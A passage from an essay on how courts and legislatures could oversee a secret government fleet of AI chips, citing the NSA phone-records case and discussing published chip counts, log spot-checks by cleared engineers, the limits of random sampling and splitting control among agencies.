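Such oversight has a mixed record. From 2006 a secret US court approved the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telephone records, and the congressional committees knew about it. The public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The secret court and the committees had mostly heard the government's side and could not discuss the programme with outsiders who might have disagreed.

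The United States has published the total of its national intelligence budget every year since 2007 while keeping most of the details secret. Publishing the number of chips in a confidential government fleet would similarly let legislators and journalists ask why the fleet had doubled. A law could also list the fleet's permitted uses and require a vote before the government added a new one.

Domestic overseers could use the technical designs too. Harack and colleagues note that a national regulator could use their system with a neutral facility that industry and civil society had helped to check. For a secret fleet, a court or legislature could hold the commitments to the fleet's logs and have its own cleared engineers open random entries. This is much easier than international inspection, because the engineers may lawfully read the secrets and the government doesn't have to let a rival's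 computer into the building.

Random checks can detect widespread misuse but are likely to miss a single abuse. If one task in a million is part of an illegal plot, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Overseers would also need software that searched every log for certain forbidden uses, and protected channels for staff to report problems. Dividing the fleet among agencies with different heads would make it harder for one official to take control of it all. A lower ceiling helps even if these arrangements fail, because it limits how much computing power a leader could turn against the country.
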